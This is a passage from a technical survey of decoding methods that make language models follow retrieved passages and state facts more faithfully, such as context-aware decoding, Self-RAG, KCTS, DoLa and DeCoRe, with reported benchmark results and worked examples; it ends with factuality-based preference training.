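CAD can also give too much weight to very improbable tokens. With α set to 1, a good candidate with a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.3 without it gets a weight of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. An irrelevant token whose probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.001 gets a weight of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.0, which makes it nearly as likely. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) shows what such errors can look like. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, a model using CAD wrote about a police officer who had climbed the stairs in record time.

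Wang and colleagues tested CAD on passages that always matched the model's prior knowledge, the opposite of NQ-Swap. They built this test set by collecting Llama-3-70B's own answers to 500 questions and inserting them into the passages. CAD lowered the model's accuracy on this set from 88.2% to 64.0%, but raised it from 51.6% to 79.6% on NQ-Swap.

Almost any added text shifts the probabilities a little, so CAD usually changes them even when the passage adds nothing. In theory, the ratio would then be 1 and CAD would leave every probability unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the order of the 20 most probable tokens before and after CAD. The rank correlation was 0.56 on NQ-Swap and 0.57 on the matching passages, so CAD reordered the candidates about as much in both settings.

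### Choosing α

In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran CAD at four strengths on six instruction-tuned models: four sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7B to 14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used two sets of passages altered to support a false answer and three sets of ordinary passages. The table shows their average changes from ordinary sampling, in points, next to the two worked examples.

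| α | Probability of "Three" (World Cup) | Probability of A (agreement) | Change on altered passages | Change on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.82 | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.73 | +5.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.12 | +8.0 | −7.7 |

An α of 0.5 gives most of the gain on altered passages with almost no loss on ordinary ones. Doubling it to 1 adds 1.9 points on altered passages and loses 2.0 on ordinary ones, so it helps overall only if more than about half of the questions involve a conflict. Few operators know their share of conflicts in advance, and half would be very high for a system that answers common questions from an encyclopedia. Almost no operator would benefit from raising α from 1 to 2.

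Tuning α on sample questions from each dataset does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues did this for Llama-3-8B on five ordinary question sets and arrived at values of 0.25 or 0.5. The tuned version of CAD averaged 59.2%, lower than the 62.9% that ordinary decoding averaged on the same sets without any contrast.

### Adjusting the strength at every token

CAD with a single α applies the same adjustment strength to every token, although the passage conflicts with the model's own prediction on few tokens in a typical answer. AdaCAD (Wang et al.) keeps the CAD formula but sets α at each step to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the passage. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Measured in bits, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no token has nonzero probability in both.

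In the agreement example the divergence is only 0.03, so A keeps a probability of 0.87. In the World Cup example it is 0.13, which raises "Three" from 0.38 to only 0.46, and "Two" remains the more probable answer. AdaCAD avoids most of the harm by making smaller corrections, but it also makes small corrections where large ones are needed.

With Llama-3-70B, AdaCAD scored 86.4% on the passages that matched the model's prior knowledge, close to ordinary decoding at 88.2%. On NQ-Swap it scored 62.8%, well above ordinary decoding at 51.6% but far below CAD at 79.6%. The largest α within an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on the matching passages, so the divergence is higher when there is conflict but still well above zero when there is none.

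Wang and colleagues report that AdaCAD scores an average of 14.2 points higher than CAD across four models and six question sets, but only 2.4 points higher than ordinary decoding. For Llama-3-8B, the improvement over ordinary decoding comes entirely from NQ-Swap. On the other five sets, AdaCAD averages 62.6% and ordinary decoding 62.9%.

Results are better for summarisation. The two predictions start out nearly identical because the first tokens of a summary are often generic, so Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3. On summaries of meeting transcripts, Llama-3-70B's factual consistency score was 76.7 with ordinary decoding, 83.9 with CAD and 85.1 with AdaCAD. A model is unlikely to know what a city council discussed on a given evening, which may be why even CAD's constant contrast did little harm.

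### Contrasting with an irrelevant passage

CAD compares a prompt that contains a passage with one that doesn't, so the difference includes any general effect of adding text. Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, instead compare the relevant passage with an irrelevant one. They start from the prediction without any passage, z_0, and add the difference between the logits under the relevant passage, z⁺, and those under the irrelevant one, z⁻:

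$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big[z_0 + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big]$$

If the irrelevant passage had no effect, z⁻ would equal z_0, and setting α to 1 would give ordinary decoding with the relevant passage. A smaller α would give a compromise between the model's prior knowledge and the passage, whereas CAD amplifies the passage's influence beyond its effect in ordinary decoding.

Zhao and colleagues tried a fixed α of 1 and a rule that sets α from the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its most likely token. If the model is more confident without the passage, α is 1 minus that confidence. Otherwise, α is the confidence with the passage. In the World Cup example, the model is 95% confident without the passage and 62% confident with it, so α is only 0.05 and the model still gives the outdated answer, "Two".

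The compromise is useful when the model knows the subject well. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-70B answered 79.7% of questions correctly with no passage and 76.1% with one. The confidence rule raised accuracy to 81.7%, while CAD with a fixed α of 0.5 lowered it to 31.4%. On NQ, the fixed α raised accuracy from 56.1% with ordinary decoding to 58.9%, and the confidence rule slightly lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues used whichever rule had scored higher in their later analyses, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would for a user who had to choose in advance. On their own version of NQ-Swap, the method gained only 0.7 to 2.4 points over ordinary decoding across four models.

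Lee and colleagues tested a more forceful variant of CAD that uses the same formula but replaces the empty prompt with one containing another question's passage. It gained 5.8 points on altered passages and lost only 0.3 on ordinary ones. They also found that CAD made correct answers wrong more often when the model could answer correctly without the passage (15.1% of cases) than when it could not (11.5%), as expected from the agreement example. This difference disappeared when the contrasting prompt contained another question's passage.

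### Several passages at once

Retrievers usually return several passages, and most of them may be useless. Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, run the model separately on each passage and average the log probabilities. They give more weight to passages under which the model is more certain. Certainty here means low entropy, where the entropy H of a prediction is the average of −log p over its tokens. Passage j gets the weight

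$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-H_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-H_k/\tau)}$$

Suppose one passage gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each. The entropies of these distributions are 0.33 and 0.69. At a τ of 0.25, which Qiu and colleagues use for Llama-3-8B, the first passage gets 81% of the weight. At 0.1, which they use for the other models, it gets 98%. They recompute the weights at every token, so different passages can get the most weight in different parts of an answer.

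The model's certainty was a better guide than the retriever's ranking. In a test with one relevant passage among many similar ones, the retriever ranked it first in only about 57% of cases. Weighting by entropy also removed the effect of a passage's position in the prompt, which matters because models often miss an answer in the middle of a long context.

Qiu and colleagues then contrast this average with the model's prediction without any passage, taken from the later layer whose prediction is least certain. With Llama-2-7B, weighting by entropy gained 2.5 points over putting all passages in one prompt, and the contrast raised the gain to 11.7. With Mistral-7B the gain was 4.3 points both with and without the contrast, and with Llama-3-8B it was 1.2 and 1.0. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the newer models were less distracted by their prior knowledge. Plain CAD reduced Mistral's accuracy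 on one set of web questions from 47.7% to 41.5%.

*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends this approach to passages that contradict each other. It uses confidence in each document and token to choose which source to favour and which to contrast it with. Its largest gains were on DRQA, a new set of questions about conflicting facts, modelled on business research. However, an incorrect document can also produce a confident prediction. For example, a page that plainly names Sydney as Australia's capital could produce more confident, lower-entropy predictions than a rambling page that mentions Canberra once.

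### Choosing one prediction instead of mixing two

Tao and Agrawal argue that a decoder should often leave the logits alone. Their method, No-Worse CAD, also computes the predictions with and without the passage, but it usually copies one of them. At each token it applies these steps in order:

1. If the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most 0.3, and the top token without the passage leads the runner-up by at least 0.30 in probability, use the prediction without the passage.
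2. Otherwise, if the top token with the passage leads by at least 0.05, use the prediction with the passage.
3. Otherwise, use a CAD-style contrast.

If the first step applies at every token and the decoder always picks the most probable token, the answer is exactly what the model would have written without the passage. No method that always adjusts the logits can guarantee this. In the agreement example, the rule returns A with probability 0.98.

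The rule also returns "Two" in the World Cup example, because the divergence of 0.13 is below the threshold and "Two" leads by 0.91 without the passage. The second step would also have kept "Two", which leads by 0.24 with the passage. No-Worse CAD follows a passage when the model already does, but it rarely corrects a model that ignores one. Tao and Agrawal found that only 1–2% of tokens reached the contrast. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the method gained 0.3 points on altered passages and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

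No-Worse CAD also offers less protection against misleading passages than its name suggests. Tao and Agrawal wrote passages that contain a plausible wrong detail, such as a nearby year, but not the answer. In a sample of 100 such questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 50% correctly without a passage, 29% with one, and 31% with one under No-Worse CAD. A plausible wrong detail can move the prediction past the threshold, and the rule then relies on the passage. Their main tests show larger benefits, but those tests use questions that the model had already answered correctly with high confidence, where the first step is most likely to apply. They also tuned the thresholds on the same questions.

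### Checking an answer before changing it

All of these rules adjust tokens without first checking whether the ordinary answer was fine, whereas Lee and colleagues' Accept-or-Repair procedure checks first. The model samples a plain answer with the passage in its prompt. If the words of that answer appear in the passage, the procedure returns it unchanged. Otherwise it samples up to two replacements, the first with CAD and the second with a contrast against a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage. It returns the first replacement that appears in the passage.

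A further rule, the memory veto, applies when no replacement appears in the passage. The model answers the question once without the passage. If that answer is also missing from the passage, the procedure rejects any replacement that repeats it and returns the first remaining one. The World Cup example depends on this rule because the passage lists three years but contains neither "Two" nor "Three". Both answers therefore fail the string check, and the veto then excludes "Two".

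The next table shows Lee and colleagues' results for the same six models. The first row shows average scores, and the other rows show differences from those scores in points. The last column shows the total number of tokens processed, relative to ordinary sampling.

| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| CAD, α = 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 | 1.18 |
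| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | 1.18 |
| CAD against another question's passage | +5.8 | −0.3 | 2.00 |
| No-Worse CAD | +0.3 | +0.1 | 1.18 |
| Instruction to use only the passage | +2.2 | 0.0 | 1.03 |
| Accept-or-Repair | +12.5 | +2.3 | 1.71 |

Lee and colleagues trace the improvement by splitting the plain answers into those that appear in the passage and those that don't. On ordinary passages, CAD gained 1.3 points on answers missing from the passage but lost 3.4 points on those present. Accept-or-Repair keeps the gain and avoids the loss. CAD turned 12.2% of correct answers on ordinary passages into errors, compared with 2.7% for sampling again and four out of 24,639 for Accept-or-Repair.

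The contrast still contributes a good deal. When Lee and colleagues replaced both contrastive repairs with fresh samples from a prompt requiring strict use of the passage, the gain on altered passages fell from 12.5 points to 7.6. Checking first also makes a strong contrast safer, because the procedure then applies it only to answers that are probably wrong. The procedure kept its lead on larger models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. On Llama-3.1-70B, CAD did no better overall than ordinary sampling.

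The check is crude. It accepts every "yes" or "no", and it rejects "Ghana" if the passage contains only "Ghanaian". It also accepts wrong answers that happen to occur in the passage. On ordinary passages, about 15% of the answers it accepted had little or no overlap with the right one. Lee and colleagues tested short answers and single sentences. A biography that paraphrases its sources would need a verifier like those in the previous section, which would make the method much less simple.

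### The price of the second pass

CAD adds only 18% to the number of tokens processed, because its second prompt contains the question but not the passage. Decoding time rises more, because the model must make two predictions for every new token. Lee and colleagues found that CAD took 1.32 times as long as ordinary sampling with Qwen3-8B on an A100 graphics processor. Accept-or-Repair took 1.30 times as long on ordinary passages, where it accepts most answers at once. Zhao and colleagues report about three times the ordinary decoding time for their method, which needs three predictions per token. Running passages in parallel can limit the added time. Qiu and colleagues report an increase of at most 18% with up to 20 passages.

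The need for logits is a harder limit. Tao and Agrawal found that misleading passages also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but they could not try any contrastive method on either model because they lacked access to the logits. Users of such models can still instruct them to rely only on the passage.

### False and irrelevant passages

With a false passage, such as the page that names Sydney as Australia's capital, CAD pushes the model towards the error. Accept-or-Repair goes further. If the model correctly answers "Canberra" and the page never mentions that city, the procedure discards the answer, and the memory veto blocks any replacement that repeats it. Accept-or-Repair's gain of 12.5 points on altered passages means that it more often repeats what those passages say, whether or not it is true. Lee and colleagues warn that support from a passage does not establish that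 an answer is correct.

Irrelevant passages create a similar problem. An irrelevant passage usually won't contain the correct answer the model already knows, so Accept-or-Repair treats that answer as an error and favours a different one. Lee and colleagues' ordinary test sets all supply text that supports the right answer, so their results do not measure how often this happens. No-Worse CAD does better if the passage barely changes the prediction, because it then keeps the model's own answer.

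The right method therefore depends on whether the retrieved text or the model's own knowledge is more reliable. Strong contrast or Accept-or-Repair suits a company that answers questions from its current price list, because the list should override the model. When answers come from arbitrary web pages, these methods would repeat the pages' errors, so a weaker contrast or a separate check on the pages would be safer.

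## Decoding guided by a checker or by the model's own internals

Accept-or-Repair checks an answer only once it is complete. That works for a name or a date, but in a biography an early mistake can lead to others long before the end. Several methods therefore score the text as the model writes it. Others use no checker and look for a signal inside the model by comparing its layers or switching off some of its parts.

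### Why an unfinished sentence is hard to judge

Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) point out in *KCTS* that groundedness, their term for support by a reference text, is well defined only for finished text. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma was born in" is neither true nor false, because the next word could be Paris or Vienna. A checker for partial text therefore has to predict how the rest will turn out.

Training such a checker requires a label for every partial text, but most data has labels only for whole responses. FUDGE, an earlier method, cuts responses off at random points and keeps the original label. For example, if the response "Ma was born in Paris and plays the flute" is unsupported only because of the flute, FUDGE still labels "Ma was born in Paris" unsupported, and the checker learns to penalise a true statement. Choi and colleagues instead label every token 1 until the first unsupported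 one and 0 from there on. They create the errors themselves so that they know where each one starts. They cut a good response at a random point and have a language model continue it at a high temperature from an unrelated reference text.

Checkers are also less reliable on fragments. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector from attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. A model computes these weights separately in many units called attention heads. For each head, the detector compares the average weight on the supplied text with the average weight on the words the model has already written:

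$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

Chuang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a stretch of text is supported, using the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B. They trained this detector on question answering and tested it on summaries. On spans whose boundaries GPT-4o had marked, it ranked a supported span above an unsupported one 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure fell to 66% on arbitrary eight-token windows, partly because a window can mix supported and unsupported words.

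### Self-RAG: choosing each sentence by its support

Scoring whole sentences avoids much of this problem. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, train a model to judge its own sentences against retrieved passages. GPT-4 first labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each kind of judgement. Asai and colleagues trained a critic model on those labels, used the critic to insert judgements into 150,000 training examples, and trained the final model on the result. That model outputs its judgements as special tokens, so it needs no separate checker when it writes. Decoding then works as follows:

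1. The model predicts whether retrieval would help with the next sentence. If the probability of "yes" is above a threshold, the retriever returns several passages.
2. For each passage, the model judges whether it is relevant and writes a candidate sentence.
3. The model judges whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partially or not at all, and how useful the response is on a scale of 1 to 5.
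4. The decoder scores every candidate, keeps the best two, and continues from both. At the end it returns the best complete sequence.

The score of a candidate sentence y_t written from passage d is

$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + w_{\text{rel}}\,s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\,s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\,s_{\text{use}}$$

Each s is the probability of the best verdict, such as "fully supported", divided by the total probability of all verdicts of that kind. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The table applies these weights to three candidates, using illustrative numbers.

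| Candidate | Probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma was born in Paris in 1955 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.45 |
| Ma is a celebrated cellist | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| Ma was born in Paris in 1951 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.80 |

The sentence with the wrong year is the most probable of the three, but it ranks last and the decoder drops it. Without the support term, it would have ranked first with a score of 1.65.

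The 7B version of Self-RAG reached a FActScore of 81.2 on biographies. The same base model, fine-tuned on the same responses without passages or judgements and then given retrieved text, reached 78.2. On questions that need long answers with citations, citation precision was 66.9% for Self-RAG and 5.0% for the comparison model. Most of that difference probably comes from training, because the comparison model was never trained with retrieved passages. Removing the support term from the score is a better test of the decoding, and doing so lowered results on the same questions. Raising the term's weight improved citation precision but made the text less fluent. The 7B model also scored slightly higher than the 13B model on biographies, which Asai and colleagues attribute to the 7B model's shorter answers.

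### KCTS: searching ahead at every token

Knowledge-constrained tree search (KCTS) leaves the language model frozen and adds a separate checker. Its target distribution is proportional to P(y | x) f(y, k), where f is the checker's estimate of the probability that the reference text k supports the response y. This is the target distribution from the first section with log f as the reward and β equal to 1.

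A simple decoder multiplies each candidate token's probability by the checker's score for the text so far. KCTS looks further ahead. It repeatedly follows a branch of possible continuations, extends it by one token, scores the longer text, and averages that score into every token along the branch. At each fork it follows the token i with the highest value of

$$\bar V_i + c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i}$$

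The first term is the average score of the continuations tried so far from token i. P_i is the token's probability under the language model, n_i is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the fork, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term therefore favours probable tokens that the search has rarely tried. After a fixed number of rounds, the decoder writes the most visited token and repeats the search for the next one.

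Choi and colleagues tested KCTS with the 3-billion-parameter model Flan-T5-XL on conversations based on a Wikipedia passage. Groundedness, measured automatically out of 100, was 75.7 with ordinary decoding and 83.5 with FUDGE. Adding tree search to a checker trained on FUDGE's kind of labels raised it only to 83.9, while KCTS's new labels reached 87.9 without search and 91.8 with it. The quality of the checker therefore mattered more than search. Naturalness fell from 71.7 to 62.3, and the responses copied more of the passage. Three human judges, two of whom co-wrote the paper, rated KCTS's groundedness at 2.37 out of 3, compared with 1.95 for ordinary decoding.

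In another test, the search chose only the first five tokens and the model finished the response alone. Groundedness still rose to 85.9, so the opening tokens strongly affect how grounded a response is. Limiting the search to these tokens also saves a lot of computation. Each round of search runs both the language model and the checker, so 50 rounds for every token of a 200-token answer would require 10,000 runs of each. Choi and colleagues supplied the correct passage every time, so their results do not reflect the effect of retrieval errors.

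### From chunks to whole responses

The Lookback Lens detector can't be used to choose between single tokens, because the attention weights at a given step are the same for every candidate. Chuang and colleagues therefore sample eight continuations of eight tokens each, keep the one with the highest detector score, and repeat. On 1,000 news articles, this raised the share of Llama-2-7B's summaries that GPT-4o judged correct from 49.0% to 58.6%. Sampling the same way but scoring with detectors based on the model's hidden states (its internal activations) gave at most 48.9%, so the improvement came from the Lookback Lens detector and not from the extra sampling. Continuations of four tokens gave a smaller gain, to 53.2%, and continuations of sixteen reached 57.7%.

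In best-of-N selection, the model writes N complete responses, a verifier scores each one, and the system returns the best. The verifier checks finished claims in context, as in ordinary evaluation, and can detect contradictions between sentences. The drawback is that the system can't keep a response's correct sentences without its incorrect ones. Suppose a response has ten sentences and each is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Only 11% of responses are error-free, so a set of eight includes at least one error-free response 60% of the time. Picking each sentence from eight candidates would give an error-free response almost every time, for the same amount of sampled text.

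That calculation assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead that 40% of a model's answers are true, and the checker accepts all the true answers and 20% of the false ones. Among accepted answers, 0.40/0.52, or 77%, are true, and sampling more answers cannot raise that share. Longer searches also give the system more chances to find false text that the checker accepts.

The model must also produce a good candidate. Best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N, so a true answer with a probability of 0.001 reaches at most 0.008 with eight samples. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined wrong answers that instruction-tuned models had given with an average token probability of at least 95%, and sampled ten more answers to each question. In 68% of cases, the samples reproduced the same false answer.

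### DoLa: late layers against earlier ones

Without a document or checker, the contrast has to come from the model itself. A decoder can compare the model with a weakened version of itself, whereas CAD compares prompts with and without a passage.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often 32 or more, and normally converts only the last layer's output into a prediction. Applying the same conversion to any earlier layer's output gives a provisional prediction. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), introduced in 2023, rests on the assumption that factual knowledge enters gradually in the later layers. If so, tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one should be more factual.

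At each step, DoLa compares the final layer's prediction with those of a chosen set of earlier layers and selects the earlier layer whose prediction differs most by Jensen-Shannon divergence. It then divides each token's final probability by its probability at that layer, and normalises the results. It also removes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability. The table shows an invented example for the capital of Australia.

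| Token | Final layer | Earlier layer | Ratio | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Melbourne | 0.04 | 0.002 | 20 | 0 |

Canberra overtakes Sydney because most of its probability appeared late. Melbourne has the highest ratio, and only the cut-off keeps it from winning.

Now suppose that Sydney and Canberra both have a probability of 0.0001 at the earlier layer. Their ratios are 5,000 and 4,000, so Sydney stays ahead after the contrast. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models on TruthfulQA, where the correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities through most of the layers and then rose sharply at the same layer.

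They also re-tested DoLa on ten models. The original work had tested only the first Llama family and had summed unnormalised scores as if they were log probabilities, which can favour some answers because of their length. The table gives corrected accuracy in per cent, without and with DoLa, on TruthfulQA questions with one right option and on FACTOR, where the model must prefer the true continuation of a news text.

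| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

Only the first Llama model improved clearly on both tests, even though Da Silva and colleagues report results from the best settings they found for each model.

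*PruneCD* (2025) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa nearly always selects the lowest layer it is allowed to use, whatever the token. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using attention to choose the layer instead, but a better choice would not help if the competing answers appear at the same layer.

DoLa also does little to correct confident errors. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, the cut-off is 0.095, but all other tokens share only 0.05, so none of them qualifies and DoLa returns the top token. Huang and colleagues tested DoLa and four other defences, such as cautious prompts and self-correction, on such errors. The defences removed at most about 8% of the errors when they had to preserve at least 97% of correct answers.

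*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) raises a further doubt. It found that in free-form image descriptions, the improvement came entirely from a cut-off on improbable tokens, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, and not from the contrast itself. The same comparison is easy to run on text models, where a contrastive method should have to beat greedy decoding, not just ordinary sampling.

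### DeCoRe: switching off the heads that copy

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) weakens the model more deliberately, by disabling retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from the prompt. Earlier research identified these heads by hiding a sentence in a long text, asking the model about it, and counting how often each head attended to the words the model copied. DeCoRe sets the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero, then applies the CAD formula with this masked model in place of the model without the passage.

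In DeCoRe's main version, the strength α is the entropy of the full model's prediction, so the contrast is strong only when the model is uncertain. In the World Cup example from the previous section, the entropy is 0.66. If masking had the same effect as removing the passage, DeCoRe would raise the probability of "Three" from 0.38 to 0.76, whereas AdaCAD raised it to only 0.46. Like CAD, DeCoRe can lower the probability of an answer that the passage and the model agree on, but by less. In the earlier example of such agreement, the probability of answer A would fall from 0.88 to 0.78.

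DeCoRe relies on the assumption that a model without its retrieval heads makes the errors one wants to avoid, not just arbitrary ones. Gema and colleagues tested models before and after masking these heads. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers correctly from an altered passage until they mask ten heads. If the assumption holds, DeCoRe should help most when the answer is in the prompt. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, with a fixed α for DeCoRe. The first three columns are percentages of correct answers, and the last is the FactKB score for factual consistency.

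| Decoding | Altered passages (NQ-Swap) | Ordinary passages (NQ) | No passage (TriviaQA) | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.6 | 69.7 | 56.6 | 47.6 |
| CAD | 74.2 | 69.8 | – | 67.2 |
| DoLa, upper layers | 61.0 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 48.5 |
| DeCoRe | 64.4 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 64.1 |

Setting α by entropy raised DeCoRe to 66.1 on both NQ-Swap and summaries. DeCoRe can run without a separate document, but its gain is then only 0.3 points, so it improves faithfulness to a prompt much more than recall of facts. DoLa barely differs from greedy decoding in any column, which is consistent with Da Silva and colleagues' results.

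### Inside a multi-hop agent

Some questions require several searches, such as finding a person's father and then that man's father. Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, tested CAD, DoLa and DeCoRe in ReAct agents. In ReAct, the model writes a thought, chooses an action such as a search, reads the result, and repeats until it gives an answer. They used Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 500 questions from each of three datasets, kept each decoder's default settings, and ran each experiment three times. The table gives F1 scores for word overlap with the right answer, and its last column gives the share of HotpotQA runs that ended with an answer in the required format.

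| Model and decoding | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, ordinary | 19.5 | 43.1 | 10.3 | 47.9% |
| Qwen2, CAD | 28.5 | 51.8 | 11.3 | 74.5% |
| Qwen2, DoLa | 32.6 | 42.4 | 11.9 | 68.2% |
| Qwen2, DeCoRe | 26.7 | 49.3 | 12.0 | 68.2% |
| Llama 3, ordinary | 34.7 | 54.6 | 11.7 | 62.2% |
| Llama 3, CAD | 27.0 | 51.4 | 11.2 | 50.6% |
| Llama 3, DoLa | 35.7 | 55.1 | 11.5 | 62.6% |
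| Llama 3, DeCoRe | 29.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 | 54.4% |

Murphy and colleagues stress that at least one of the three decoders beat ordinary decoding in all six cases. This test is generous because it selects the best decoder for each case after the fact. Individually, the decoders improved eight of nine results for Qwen2 but only three of nine for Llama 3. The largest gain for Llama 3 was 1.0 point, and the largest loss was 8.5 points.

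Much of the change seems to come from the format. If unfinished runs score zero, dividing F1 by the share of completed runs gives the average F1 of the completed runs. For Qwen2 on HotpotQA, this is about 41 with ordinary decoding, 38 with CAD and 39 with DeCoRe, so those two decoders helped the agent finish but didn't improve its answers. Only DoLa, at 48, seems to have improved the answers themselves. For Llama 3, all four figures lie between 53 and 57. The comparison is rough because the additional questions an agent completes may be harder.

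CAD did remove some faithfulness errors. In one case, the agent using ordinary decoding named Ansegisel as the paternal grandfather of Pepin of Herstal, although he was Pepin's father according to the retrieved text. With CAD, the agent searched for Ansegisel's father and found the right answer.

When the system retrieved one paragraph per question, that paragraph contained the answer to only 28% of HotpotQA questions, and all three decoders lowered Qwen2's score. Murphy and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the missing evidence. This explains the loss with CAD, but it explains the larger loss with DoLa less clearly, because DoLa does not compare predictions with and without the paragraph.

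### Choosing a method

Best-of-N is the only one of these methods that needs just the finished text. KCTS needs the probabilities of candidate tokens. DoLa, DeCoRe and Lookback Lens need access to the model's layers or attention heads, so in practice they require open weights. Self-RAG requires fine-tuning.

DoLa adds the least delay because it runs the model once per token, while DeCoRe runs it twice. Best-of-N multiplies the computation by N, but the model can generate the responses in parallel, so the wait is roughly the time for the longest response plus the check. The user sees nothing until then, so best-of-N suits a written report better than a live conversation. KCTS must finish a search before writing each token, so it makes sense only for short texts or the first few tokens of longer ones.

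How much text the checker scores at a time should depend on how good the checker is. A team can test how often it prefers a supported text to an unsupported one, first with fragments and then with full sentences, using a few hundred examples from the team's own subject. If the checker does well only on sentences, scoring tokens will mostly add noise. If it is weak on both, a larger N will not help, and a team that trusts its documents would do better with CAD. For a team with neither documents nor a good checker, the results on Llama 3 and Qwen 2 give little reason to expect DoLa or DeCoRe to beat greedy decoding.

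## Building preference pairs from factuality scores

Like best-of-N selection, preference training starts from several scored responses to a prompt. It groups them into preference pairs, with one response in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then uses these pairs to adjust the model's weights, without a separate reward model.

### The 2023 recipe

Most later work builds on the recipe that Tian and colleagues published in 2023:

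1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the model, at a temperature of 1.
2. Score each response, either with FActScore or by the model's own confidence.
3. Form every possible pair of responses to the same prompt, and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred.
4. Drop the pairs with equal scores.
5. Fine-tune the model to reproduce all the sampled responses, good and bad, then train it on the pairs with DPO.

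For example, four responses with scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.80 form six pairs. Dropping the tied pair leaves five. Each response with a score of 0.55 is preferred in one pair and rejected in another. The pairs keep only the order of the scores, so a pair with scores of 0.80 and 0.79 counts as much as a pair with scores of 0.80 and 0.30.

Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each of their 296 training and 59 test subjects. For medical questions, they used 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. This gives at most 13,320 biography pairs and 13,500 medical pairs for training, and no human had to label them.

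The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B as the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per response. Llama-2-chat is Meta's chat version of the model, trained on human preferences. Inference-time intervention shifts the model's internal activations during generation, in a direction learned from correct and incorrect claims.

| Method | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Biographies: share correct | Medical: correct / incorrect | Medical: share correct |
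|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the samples only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DoLa | 13.4 / 5.8 | 69.6% | 9.7 / 4.4 | 69.0% |
| Inference-time intervention | 18.5 / 5.8 | 76.0% | 11.0 / 4.1 | 73.0% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |

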